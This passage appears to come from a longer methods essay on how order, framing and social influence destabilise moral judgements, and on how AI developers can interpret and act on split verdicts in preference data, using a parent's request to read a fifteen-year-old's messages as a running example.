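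Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from slightly good to slightly bad on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People who had just condemned pushing seem to have judged the switch by the same standard. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

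Philosophers were not detectably less affected than the others, even those who specialised in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion about these cases. The comparisons for these two subgroups are less certain because the groups are smaller.

Judgements about a parent's request to read a fifteen-year-old's messages could depend on which case respondents see first, as judgements about the trolley problem's Switch case can. Respondents who have just condemned a parent for reading a seventeen-year-old's messages to a counsellor may judge the fifteen-year-old's parent more harshly than respondents who have just approved of checking a seven-year-old's tablet. Giving each order to half the respondents prevents one order from determining the whole group's result, but it does not show how any one respondent would have answered in the other order.

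### Rewording the case

The same experiment included a choice between two responses to a disease that will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Half of the participants instead read the same outcomes described by how many people would die. A second version replaced the disease with a nuclear meltdown. In the first of these scenarios that they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% when they read about people dying. Among other academics, 43% and 83% did. McDonald (2021) calls this a valence framing effect, because it depends on whether the text describes the options by their good or bad outcomes.

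One explanation is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Their choices would then be reasonable answers to slightly different questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because the pattern should have been just as strong in the second scenario, where people saw the opposite wording, but choices there were closer to an even split.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that framing effects are too small to discredit moral judgements. She leaves out cases like the disease problem, because choosing a programme is different from judging whether an act is right. In one study she includes, 88% of participants thought it worse to cheat a friend than a stranger when they read about the stranger first, and 66% when they read about the friend first. The difference is 22 points, so she infers that about 78% of people would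 have given the same answer in either order. The average across the significant effects in her survey of experiments was 80%.

The calculation assumes that changing the frame moves everyone in the same direction. Suppose 60 of 100 people accept the parent's request under each of two wordings, but 15 accept it only under the first and another 15 only under the second. The totals are identical, even though 30 people's verdicts depend on the wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups can't accurately measure how much framing matters, and they gave both versions to the same people. A drawback of this design is that people may notice the repetition and try to be consistent.

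Demaree-Cotton also expects framing to matter less for everyday issues on which people have strong opinions. That may be true of the easy cases about the parent and the phone, but it is less reassuring for the contested ones, because some people judging them will be close to the point where their own judgement would switch.

Rini offers another defence in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. She points out that the philosophers had probably taught or written about trolley cases for years and could have repeated their settled opinions. Since many didn't, she suspects that the 2012 experiments recorded fleeting or uncertain reactions rather than the considered judgements on which philosophers base their theories. Buckwalter replies in *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* that she gives no evidence for the empirical premises of her objection. The 2015 result for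 philosophers who reported stable opinions also counts against her objection, unless they were wrong about how stable their opinions were.

Rini's distinction is useful for aligning AI systems even if she is wrong about philosophers. A first answer to an unfamiliar request may well be a fleeting reaction, and respondents can't always tell whether theirs is. Asking them how sure they are helps, but testing their answers helps more.

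### Changing the scale

Whether a judgement has changed can depend on how the researcher recorded it. On a scale where 7 is fully acceptable, a respondent might rate the parent's search 3 under one wording and 1 under another, but would probably answer "unacceptable" both times on a yes-or-no question. Someone who moves from 4 to 5 might change her yes-or-no answer. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if people's intuitions are fairly stable, framing can still change how strong they are.

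A researcher can compare scales by giving half the sample the yes-or-no question and the other half the ratings. The two groups should put the cases in roughly the same order, for example with secret searches below open ones. If secrecy affects the answers a lot on one scale but hardly on the other, one of the questions is probably measuring something else, such as dislike of the parent.

### Adding facts

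Adding a new fact about the family creates a different case. Suppose a respondent rejects the search, then accepts it after learning that an adult stranger has asked to meet the girl. The respondent's judgement about the original case may still be the same. Researchers should therefore present the original case again later, without the new fact.

General evidence can show whether a judgement depends on a belief about facts. A respondent might accept secret monitoring because she expects it to catch predators early, then change her mind after reading that it rarely does. To check that she is responding to the content and not just to being told something, the researcher can give other respondents an equally credible finding that points the other way, as long as both findings are real. If people move in the same direction whichever finding they read, they may only be guessing what the researcher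 wants.

### Showing people the vote

Other people's verdicts can also change someone's judgement, even though those verdicts add no information about the girl or her parent. In a September 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, seeing Reddit's vote shifted participants' judgements. Other groups saw how certain the commenters on each side were, or saw both the vote and the certainty, while the control group did an unrelated task about topics.

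Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weaker if the verdict changed or the person became less confident, and as stronger if the verdict stayed the same and confidence rose. The second column of figures leaves out people who were already as confident as the scale allowed:

| Information shown | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
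| The vote | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

According to the researchers' model, among people who saw only the vote, the odds of a judgement weakening rose by roughly 57% for each extra ten percentage points of disagreement with the person's verdict. When people saw only how certain each side was, 18.5% of judgements weakened if the person's own side was the less certain one, compared with 5.3% otherwise.

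With both kinds of information, judgements held better when a person's own side was more certain, but mainly for people in the majority. Their judgements weakened 4.0% of the time when their side was at least as certain as the other, and 11.7% when it was less certain. For the minority, the figures were 18.1% and 20.3%, which is not a clear difference. Judgements were less likely to weaken if people were more confident at the start, but the seriousness of the dilemma made no consistent difference.

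The experiment measured only immediate reactions, mostly among English speakers. It can't show whether the revised judgements were better. Learning that most people disagree may be a good reason to think again, but the majority may share a mistake. Confident allies can also keep people from abandoning a minority view, just as easily when the view is mistaken as when it is sound.

A study of the parent's request should therefore collect everyone's verdict privately before showing any results. If the researcher also wants to know how people respond to disagreement, the answers given after seeing the results should be recorded separately. Combining them with the first answers would make the majority look larger than it is among people who judge alone. To prompt reflection, it is better to show respondents an argument from each side without saying how many people support it.

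The low rate of change in the control group does not prove that their judgements were stable, because participants answered again within minutes and could probably remember what they had said. The kidney study is a much harder test because it left days between sessions and shuffled the patients.

### Three explanations for a changed answer

Suppose a respondent accepts the search on Monday and rejects it on Friday. She may have a stable value but have made an error on one of the days, perhaps because the case is close to the line between what she accepts and what she rejects. She may have had no view before Monday and formed one from whatever the questions brought to mind. Or she may have learned something between the two days.

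Two answers can't distinguish these explanations, but a longer experiment could. A researcher randomly assigns people to begin with either a clear case of justified monitoring or a clear case of unjustified monitoring. Everyone then judges the fifteen-year-old's case in each of five weekly sessions, with the other cases in a new random order each week. Here are invented acceptance shares for the two groups:

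| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 5, if people learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error around a stable value | 55% and 35% | 45% and 45% | – |
| View formed during questioning | 55% and 35% | 55% and 35% | – |
| Learning from evidence given in week 3 | 55% and 35% | – | 30% and 30% |

If the starting case only pushed people's first answers away from stable values, its effect should fade. If people formed their views from it, the effect should last, though it could also last because they remember their first answers. If people learn from the evidence, their judgements should move in the direction it supports, and the change should carry over to similar cases they haven't seen. A control group that gets no evidence in week 3 would show how much judgements move without it.

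Different explanations can be true of different people, or of one person at different times. The kidney results fit error fairly well, because changes were most common on close decisions, but they also fit indifference. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees no difference between two patients might choose either one on different days while following a stable rule.

Some evidence suggests that people also form general views to fit their recent verdicts. In the 2012 experiments, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch-type cases first later said that using a death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push-type cases first. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this result (the figures were 59% and 62%). But it found that philosophers who had judged Drop were more likely than those who had judged Push to say that harming someone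 face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally (32% compared with 22%). If researchers ask about principles after cases, participants may therefore state principles they formed to fit their verdicts on those cases.

### Undecided, indifferent or on a par

A respondent who can't choose between two responses might think they are equally good, but the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) describes another possibility. In *The possibility of parity*, she argues that two options that are hard to compare, such as a career in accounting and one in skydiving, can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par".

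To apply her small-improvement argument to the parent's request, let *H* be a response that explains how to read the messages, and *T* one that suggests talking to the girl first. *H*⁺ is *H* with the number of a good helpline added.

1. The respondent judges that neither *H* nor *T* is better.
2. She judges that *H*⁺ is slightly better than *H*.
3. If *H* and *T* were equally good, *H*⁺ would be better than *T*.
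4. She still doesn't judge *H*⁺ better than *T*.
5. So she doesn't regard *H* and *T* as equally good.

A truly indifferent respondent, by contrast, might choose *H* over *T* half of the time, but adding the helpline should make her choose *H*⁺ over *T* nearly always. The same test could help to interpret the kidney results. The researcher could add one year of expected life to one patient and see whether respondents stop wavering. The researcher must also ask respondents to compare *H*⁺ with *H* directly, since a respondent who doesn't notice or value the helpline will fail the test for that reason alone.

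The result doesn't yet show parity, because *H* and *T* might be impossible to compare. Chang's chaining argument is meant to rule this out. It starts with a version of *H* so bad that *T* is clearly better, for example one with instructions that don't work. A series of small improvements then turns this version into *H*. Chang holds that one small improvement can't turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, so *H* and *T* must be comparable.

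The most natural objection is that the respondent is merely uncertain. Suppose she thinks *H* could be anywhere from 10 points worse than *T* to 10 points better, and the helpline is worth 1 point. *H*⁺ is then between 9 points worse and 11 points better than *T*, so she still doesn't know which to choose, even though one of them may be better. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang denies that her hard cases involve this kind of ignorance. Another objection is that "better" is too vague a word to settle such comparisons. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness, but she offers separate arguments against that explanation.

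A researcher can use a survey to find out what would help the respondent choose, though it can't settle the philosophical dispute. The researcher can ask what she would need to know, tell her, and give her time. If she then makes a choice and keeps to it, she was probably uncertain before. If she has all the facts she asked for and the helpline still makes no difference, parity becomes more plausible, though she could remain unsure how much privacy matters. In either case, forcing her to choose and counting the answer as a firm verdict would misrepresent her view.

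### Situations nobody has settled

Some new situations may be morally underdefined, meaning they have no settled verdict. People learn to apply their values in familiar circumstances, and those values can extend to unfamiliar ones in more than one reasonable way.

Law has similar gaps. The US Constitution did not say clearly what a president could do if states tried to leave the union. James Buchanan concluded that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to prevent it. Abraham Lincoln claimed that his war powers allowed him to stop it. Although both could cite existing law, neither could show that the country had already decided the question.

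Now suppose the parent instead wants the assistant to learn from the girl's messages and imitate her, so that the parent can ask the imitation what is wrong without reading the messages. This could be like reading her diary, asking a close friend of hers for advice, or interrogating her without her knowledge. People have firm views about diaries and friends, but those views don't determine which comparison is right.

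A high rate of "can't decide" answers isn't enough to show that no settled verdict is possible, because ordinary borderline cases produce it too. It would be stronger evidence if people who first compared the case to a diary and people who first compared it to a friend reached different verdicts, and kept them after hearing the other comparison and having time to think. Even that wouldn't be proof, since a better argument might later lead the two groups to agree.

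The distinction matters most when a mistake would be serious. An odd verdict about one family's chatbot does limited harm. But some cases offer a huge benefit at the risk of a huge loss, such as using a technology that would preserve people's minds but change their personalities. An AI system that extends today's judgements about such cases in one direction could commit people to something they would have rejected after more thought. It is therefore better to treat survey results on these cases as first reactions than as permission to act.

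### Does reflection help?

In the 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested a modest form of reflection. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others.

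Reflection changed some judgements. People in the reflection group were less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39% compared with 54%), and they judged pushing or dropping someone more harshly. But reflection didn't detectably reduce the effects of order or framing, for philosophers or non-philosophers, even though the study was large enough to detect fairly small differences. A judgement can therefore change on reflection and still depend on the order in which people read the cases.

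Thinking alone about a trolley case for a minute and a half is a weak form of deliberation, though, because participants received no new facts and heard no disagreement. Some people in the kidney interviews changed their minds while explaining themselves, and Toulmin's commission came close to agreement after long discussion. But without a comparison group, neither example shows how much of the change or agreement came from deliberation.

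The argument for giving the later judgement more weight is that the person has had a chance to correct mistakes. A respondent who approved of reading a daughter's messages but not a son's may be glad that someone pointed out the inconsistency. If she then rejects her first answer, it would be strange to base an assistant's behaviour on it.

But a participant's later answer may be no better considered than her first. She may have tired of the question, given in to the majority, or found an argument persuasive because it came last. Experts aren't clearly immune to such influences. Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that if the order of presentation easily sways even professional philosophers, their judgements may be too unstable to support philosophical theories. After a day of deliberation, a few hundred people may also no longer represent the parents and teenagers who will use the assistant.

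When a respondent changes her mind, the reason for the change is a better guide to which judgement to trust than which one came later. Her later judgement deserves more weight if she can say what changed her mind, still agrees with it a few weeks later, and would have reached it had the arguments come in the opposite order. Testing the last condition requires comparing groups, because each respondent can hear the arguments for the first time in only one order. Suppose half of the respondents hear the case for privacy first and half hear the case for safety first. If acceptance falls from 50% to 30% in both groups, the change probably reflects more than the influence of the argument heard last. If one group ends at 30% and the other at 60%, the result still depends on the order of the arguments, and the researcher should report the first verdicts alongside both later ones.

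## Interpreting a split verdict and turning it into guidance

Suppose 100 people judge whether an assistant should help a parent secretly read all the messages of a withdrawn fifteen-year-old, and 50 say it should. The split could reflect two firm camps or 100 undecided people. A developer should respond differently in each case, but can't tell which it is from a single round of answers.

### Wavering and disagreement

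Repeated answers can. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that person *i* accepts the case on a given day, and let *p* be the average of these chances, which is the acceptance share apart from sampling error. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the total variance of the answers is

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ

The average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) is the within-person variance, which measures how much individuals waver. The variance of *p*ᵢ is the between-person variance, which measures how much they differ from each other. For an even split, the two always add up to 0.25:

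| | Within-person | Between-person | Same answer on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Half accept 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 82% |

In the last row, each person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A researcher can't observe *p*ᵢ but can estimate both parts by asking everyone twice. The within-person variance is half the share of people who change their answer. If 18% change, it is 0.09, which leaves 0.16 between people. In the kidney experiments, about 20% of answers to the divisive pairs changed, so somewhat more than half of the variance was between people. If respondents remember and repeat their earlier answers, the retest will make the camps look firmer than they are.

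Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that people can't decide but the survey makes them choose. They prove that one forced choice per person can't distinguish random answers, firm camps and hidden indecision. Asking the same people twice identifies only the camps, and offering a "can't decide" option identifies only the indecision, so a study needs both to tell all three apart.

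Their rule for acting on the results is to ask for more information if many people are undecided, personalise if the camps are firm, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. They tested this only on simulated data. The rule also does not account for why the camps disagree, and two firm camps may differ only in what they believe the parent would find.

Small samples make a split verdict harder to interpret. When opinion splits evenly, the standard error of the acceptance share is √(0.25/*n*), which is 16 percentage points for 10 respondents and 5 points for 100. The recorded share will usually fall between about 20% and 80% with 10 people, and between 40% and 60% with 100. Asking the same people repeatedly reduces only the error that comes from individuals wavering. In the 90% and 10% example, five answers from each of 10 people reduce the standard error from 16 points to 13, while one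 answer from each of 50 people reduces it to 7.

### Why annotators disagree

Developers often inherit splits in preference datasets without knowing what caused them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets for which each annotator's choices were available. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

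The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. The main ones were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

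Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects what each person wants from a response, and that developers are wrong to treat it as error. But many of these preferences were for a shorter answer or fewer headings. If people split over two responses to the parent, a researcher should check whether one is simply twice as long as the other.

In later work, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether all these choices express preferences. They point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot. Using data from PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that annotators' inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's view of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and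 moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

They suggest excluding or giving less weight to answers from people who have no real view. This is risky for contested cases, because people also waver when a case is close to their own boundary, and excluding them would make the public look more firmly divided than it is. Inconsistent ratings of a routine greeting are a better reason to exclude someone than inconsistent verdicts on the case of the fifteen-year-old.

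Consistent answers don't prove that annotators are answering the same question, either. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would still give consistent answers when retested.

### What a single label loses

If a dataset keeps only the majority's choice, a 51–49 split looks the same as unanimity. An average keeps the size of the split but not who was on each side. This affects reward models, which score responses so that developers can train an assistant to produce high-scoring ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined labels. On average, it scored the better response 1.57 points higher when annotators agreed, and scored one response 1.22 points higher when they disagreed. An assistant trained on such scores learns to take one side of a dispute almost as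 firmly as if annotators had agreed.

Training on every individual choice did not solve the problem, because the model still gave each response a single score. Models that predict a range of scores for each response did better. On MultiPref, one of these was as good as an ordinary reward model at predicting which response annotators preferred. It was also better at spotting divisive pairs, scoring 0.62 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, while the ordinary models scored below 0.5. A score of 0.62 is good enough to help find pairs to investigate, but too low for the model to replace asking several people.

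Mixing opposite preferences can also teach a model something irrelevant. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on such mixtures tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

Keeping each annotator's ratings separate avoids much of this. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends methods that take account of individual raters when most of the variance comes from differences between them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed one for detecting toxic comments. Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men with a given mix of political views. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, and reports a typical jury's verdict and the disagreement within it.

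An analysis of 16 juries designed by moderators of online communities found that the juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white members and changed 13.6% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changes were concentrated on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating for everyone.

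Suppose that 70% of parents and 20% of teenagers accept the secret search (invented numbers). The acceptance share is 65% in a dataset with nine parents for every teenager, but 45% on a jury with equal numbers of each. The majority switches from accepting the search to not accepting it without anyone changing their opinion, so the choice of jury is a value judgement. Jury learning makes that choice visible but does not establish which jury is right.

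### Acting on a settled split

Some splits remain after the researcher has retested people, supplied the missing facts and counted the undecided separately. The developer's next step should depend on why people disagree and what the user has asked for.

Sometimes people agree about the case but read the assistant's rule differently. If a rule in a model specification is to protect the privacy of "third parties", readers may disagree about whether this includes the user's own fifteen-year-old child. The developer can clarify the rule and add the child as an example, much as OpenAI clarified parts of its Model Spec.

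If the verdict depends on a fact that only the user knows, such as whether the girl has talked about harming herself, the assistant should ask about it. Parents may lie, and a long list of questions would frustrate someone who is frightened, so the assistant should ask only about facts that change many verdicts.

The developer also has to make sure that training doesn't discourage these questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to ambiguous requests. Responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, and those that answered several interpretations averaged 8.48. An assistant trained on that judge's scores would probably ask less often.

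Presenting several views works well when a parent asks *whether* to read the messages. The assistant can explain why some people put the girl's safety first and why others think a secret search would betray her. This approach works less well when the parent asks *how* to do it, because after describing both views the assistant must still decide whether to give the instructions.

Different settings suit a case best when the person choosing the setting is also the one affected, as with how blunt the assistant's advice is. Here the parent would choose and the daughter would bear the consequences. A developer could still allow limited variation, and might let a company that sells parental controls turn on instructions for checking the phones of children under 13, provided the parent tells the child.

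Otherwise the developer has to choose a default and give reasons. An even split favours neither side, so the reasons must come from elsewhere, such as which mistake is easier to undo. Wrongly refusing instructions is usually easier to undo than wrongly giving them, because the parent can still talk to the girl but can't forget what they have read. If an adult stranger has asked to meet her, however, delay may be the worse mistake. A reasonable default would be to help with checks the girl knows about, decline secret ones unless there is evidence of serious danger, and tell the parent why. The developer should publish the acceptance share with the rule, so that nobody mistakes the default for a consensus.

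### Maximum equal approval

When an assistant presents several views, someone has to judge whether it has presented them fairly. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a criterion called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Approving of an answer doesn't mean agreeing with it, since it may also include the opposing view.

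A researcher can measure this with a survey. Here are invented results for three answers to a parent who asks whether to read the messages:

| Answer | Approval among people who favour reading | Approval among people who oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly about safety | 85% | 30% |
| Both arguments in detail | 70% | 66% |
| "Every family is different" | 40% | 40% |

Stray would choose the second answer because its 66% is the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Requiring exactly equal approval would favor the bland third answer, which both sides like less, so it seems better to treat equality as approximate.

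Stray rejects the simpler goal of an assistant that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train for that by penalising every shift in opinion, but the resulting assistant might hide good arguments or even lie to keep people's views from changing. A parent who hears a good reason to talk to the girl first should be free to change their mind.

One difficulty with the criterion is that somebody must decide what the sides are. Parents who would read everything, parents who would check only the contacts, and teenagers who object to both could count as two sides or three, and the winning answer may change with the number. If every side has equal weight, a tiny group can lower the score of an answer that nearly everyone else considers fair. People may also refuse to approve of an answer because it corrects a false belief, so the most approved answer could be less accurate. Stray says that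 the process won't always give an ideal result, and offers it as a democratic default where nothing more specific is known. The criterion is a good test of an explanation, but it can't be used to decide whether to give the parent instructions.

### Reasoning from stored verdicts

No survey can cover every request, so the assistant must extend existing verdicts to new cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang used a program to retrieve the 15 past cases whose embeddings were closest to that of the new case. People or language models then marked the precedents that would determine the decision.

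The marking step matters a great deal for the parent's request because the program will probably retrieve both the open and the secret version, and somebody must then notice that the girl knows about the search only in the open one.

The method produced a significant gain in every group but one, which moderated comments on r/AmItheAsshole. People in that group were 20 percentage points more accurate when they looked at past cases and then decided freely than when they used written rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents were less useful there because the forum tolerates doubtful comments, but they lacked the data to test this.

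The same verdicts can also fit several rules, which is a more basic problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a man who takes off his hat in church to teach his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone which features to copy.

Suppose the stored cases allow parents to check openly on an eight-year-old and a ten-year-old whom strangers have asked to meet. They forbid parents to read secretly the messages of a sixteen-year-old and a seventeen-year-old who are in no danger. At least three rules fit all four verdicts: help only if the child is under 13, help only if the parent tells the child, or help only if there is evidence of danger. They disagree about new cases:

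| New case | Under 13 | Parent tells the child | Evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 15, open, no danger | Decline | Help | Decline |
| Age 15, secret, stranger asks to meet | Decline | Decline | Help |
| Age 9, secret, no danger | Help | Decline | Decline |

Verdicts on the three new cases would distinguish between these rules, and might show that none of them is right alone. The researcher could not distinguish between them by collecting more cases like the original four.

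Legal theorists disagree about how to choose among rules that fit. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should discard the theories that don't fit the important precedents, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein prefers to stay close to particular cases, partly because people can accept the same outcome without sharing a deeper principle, which he calls an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, one respondent may reject the secret search because it wrongs the girl, and another because she will find out and stop confiding in her parents. Their agreement is enough to decide that case, but they may disagree if the parent promises to tell her afterwards, so it is worth storing people's reasons along with their verdicts.

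*Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends combining the two approaches by having people choose principles and then judge cases that show what those principles mean. When people who started from different principles reach the same verdict, the developer has a reasonably firm basis for reasoning about similar cases.

### Who decided

Even a rule that fits every verdict depends on the choices of whoever designed the study. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* criticises the case-based approach for letting experts choose the dimensions, and proposes that the public help decide which similarities between cases matter. The choice of respondents raises the same problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and warns that a narrow group of annotators can bias the models trained on it. For example, a survey of adults about teenagers' phones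 leaves out the teenagers whose messages are at stake.

A majority verdict has some claim to authority because the assistant must do something, and counting everyone's judgement equally is easier to defend than following the preferences of a few employees. But survey respondents are not elected, usually don't bear the consequences, and may not know that their answers could become a rule for millions of families. Their answers are evidence of what people accept, but they don't amount to consent from the people the rule affects.

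Majorities can also be unjust to minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes this objection to *Collective Constitutional AI*, saying that its principles reflect majority views. The objection is somewhat unfair, since a statement needed strong support in both of the groups the researchers found. However, a minority spread across both groups could still lose every vote. Dworkin held that judges should give less weight to majority opinion when basic rights are at stake. For the parent's request, a developer might decide in advance that no acceptance share, however high, would justify helping a violent parent find out which helpline a child has contacted.

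Openness would make the result easier to accept for people who disagree with it. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try other juries. They compare this to a procedure in American courts for challenging the improper removal of a juror. A developer could likewise publish the cases it tested and invite parents, teenagers and critics to submit ones it missed.

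### Testing the guidance

Before using the guidance, the developer should check that it predicts verdicts on cases that weren't used to write it. The researcher sets aside some cases at the start, ideally including a few written by people outside the team. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts then uses the written rule to predict the acceptance share for each case. If the rule predicts 30% and 36 of 100 respondents accept, chance could easily explain the gap. If the predictions are wrong by 20 points whenever the parent promises to tell the child afterwards, the rule treats that promise incorrectly. The predictions should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as guessing the average acceptance share for every case.

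A rule that predicts the original sample's verdicts may fail for teenagers, single parents or people in another country, so the developer should also test it on new respondents. If it fails for only one group, the developer has found a disagreement that the first study missed and should treat it as a new split to interpret. Several people should also apply the rule independently to the same cases. If they reach different decisions, its wording is still too vague to guide a model.

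The last check is to repeat the study, perhaps after six months, with both the original respondents and a fresh sample. If the acceptance share has shifted by about the same amount in both groups, opinion has probably changed, for example because of a widely reported case of online grooming, and the rule may need to change too. If it has shifted only among the original respondents, taking part in the study may have changed their views. If it hasn't shifted in either group but many of the original respondents have switched sides, their views were less firm than the split suggested.
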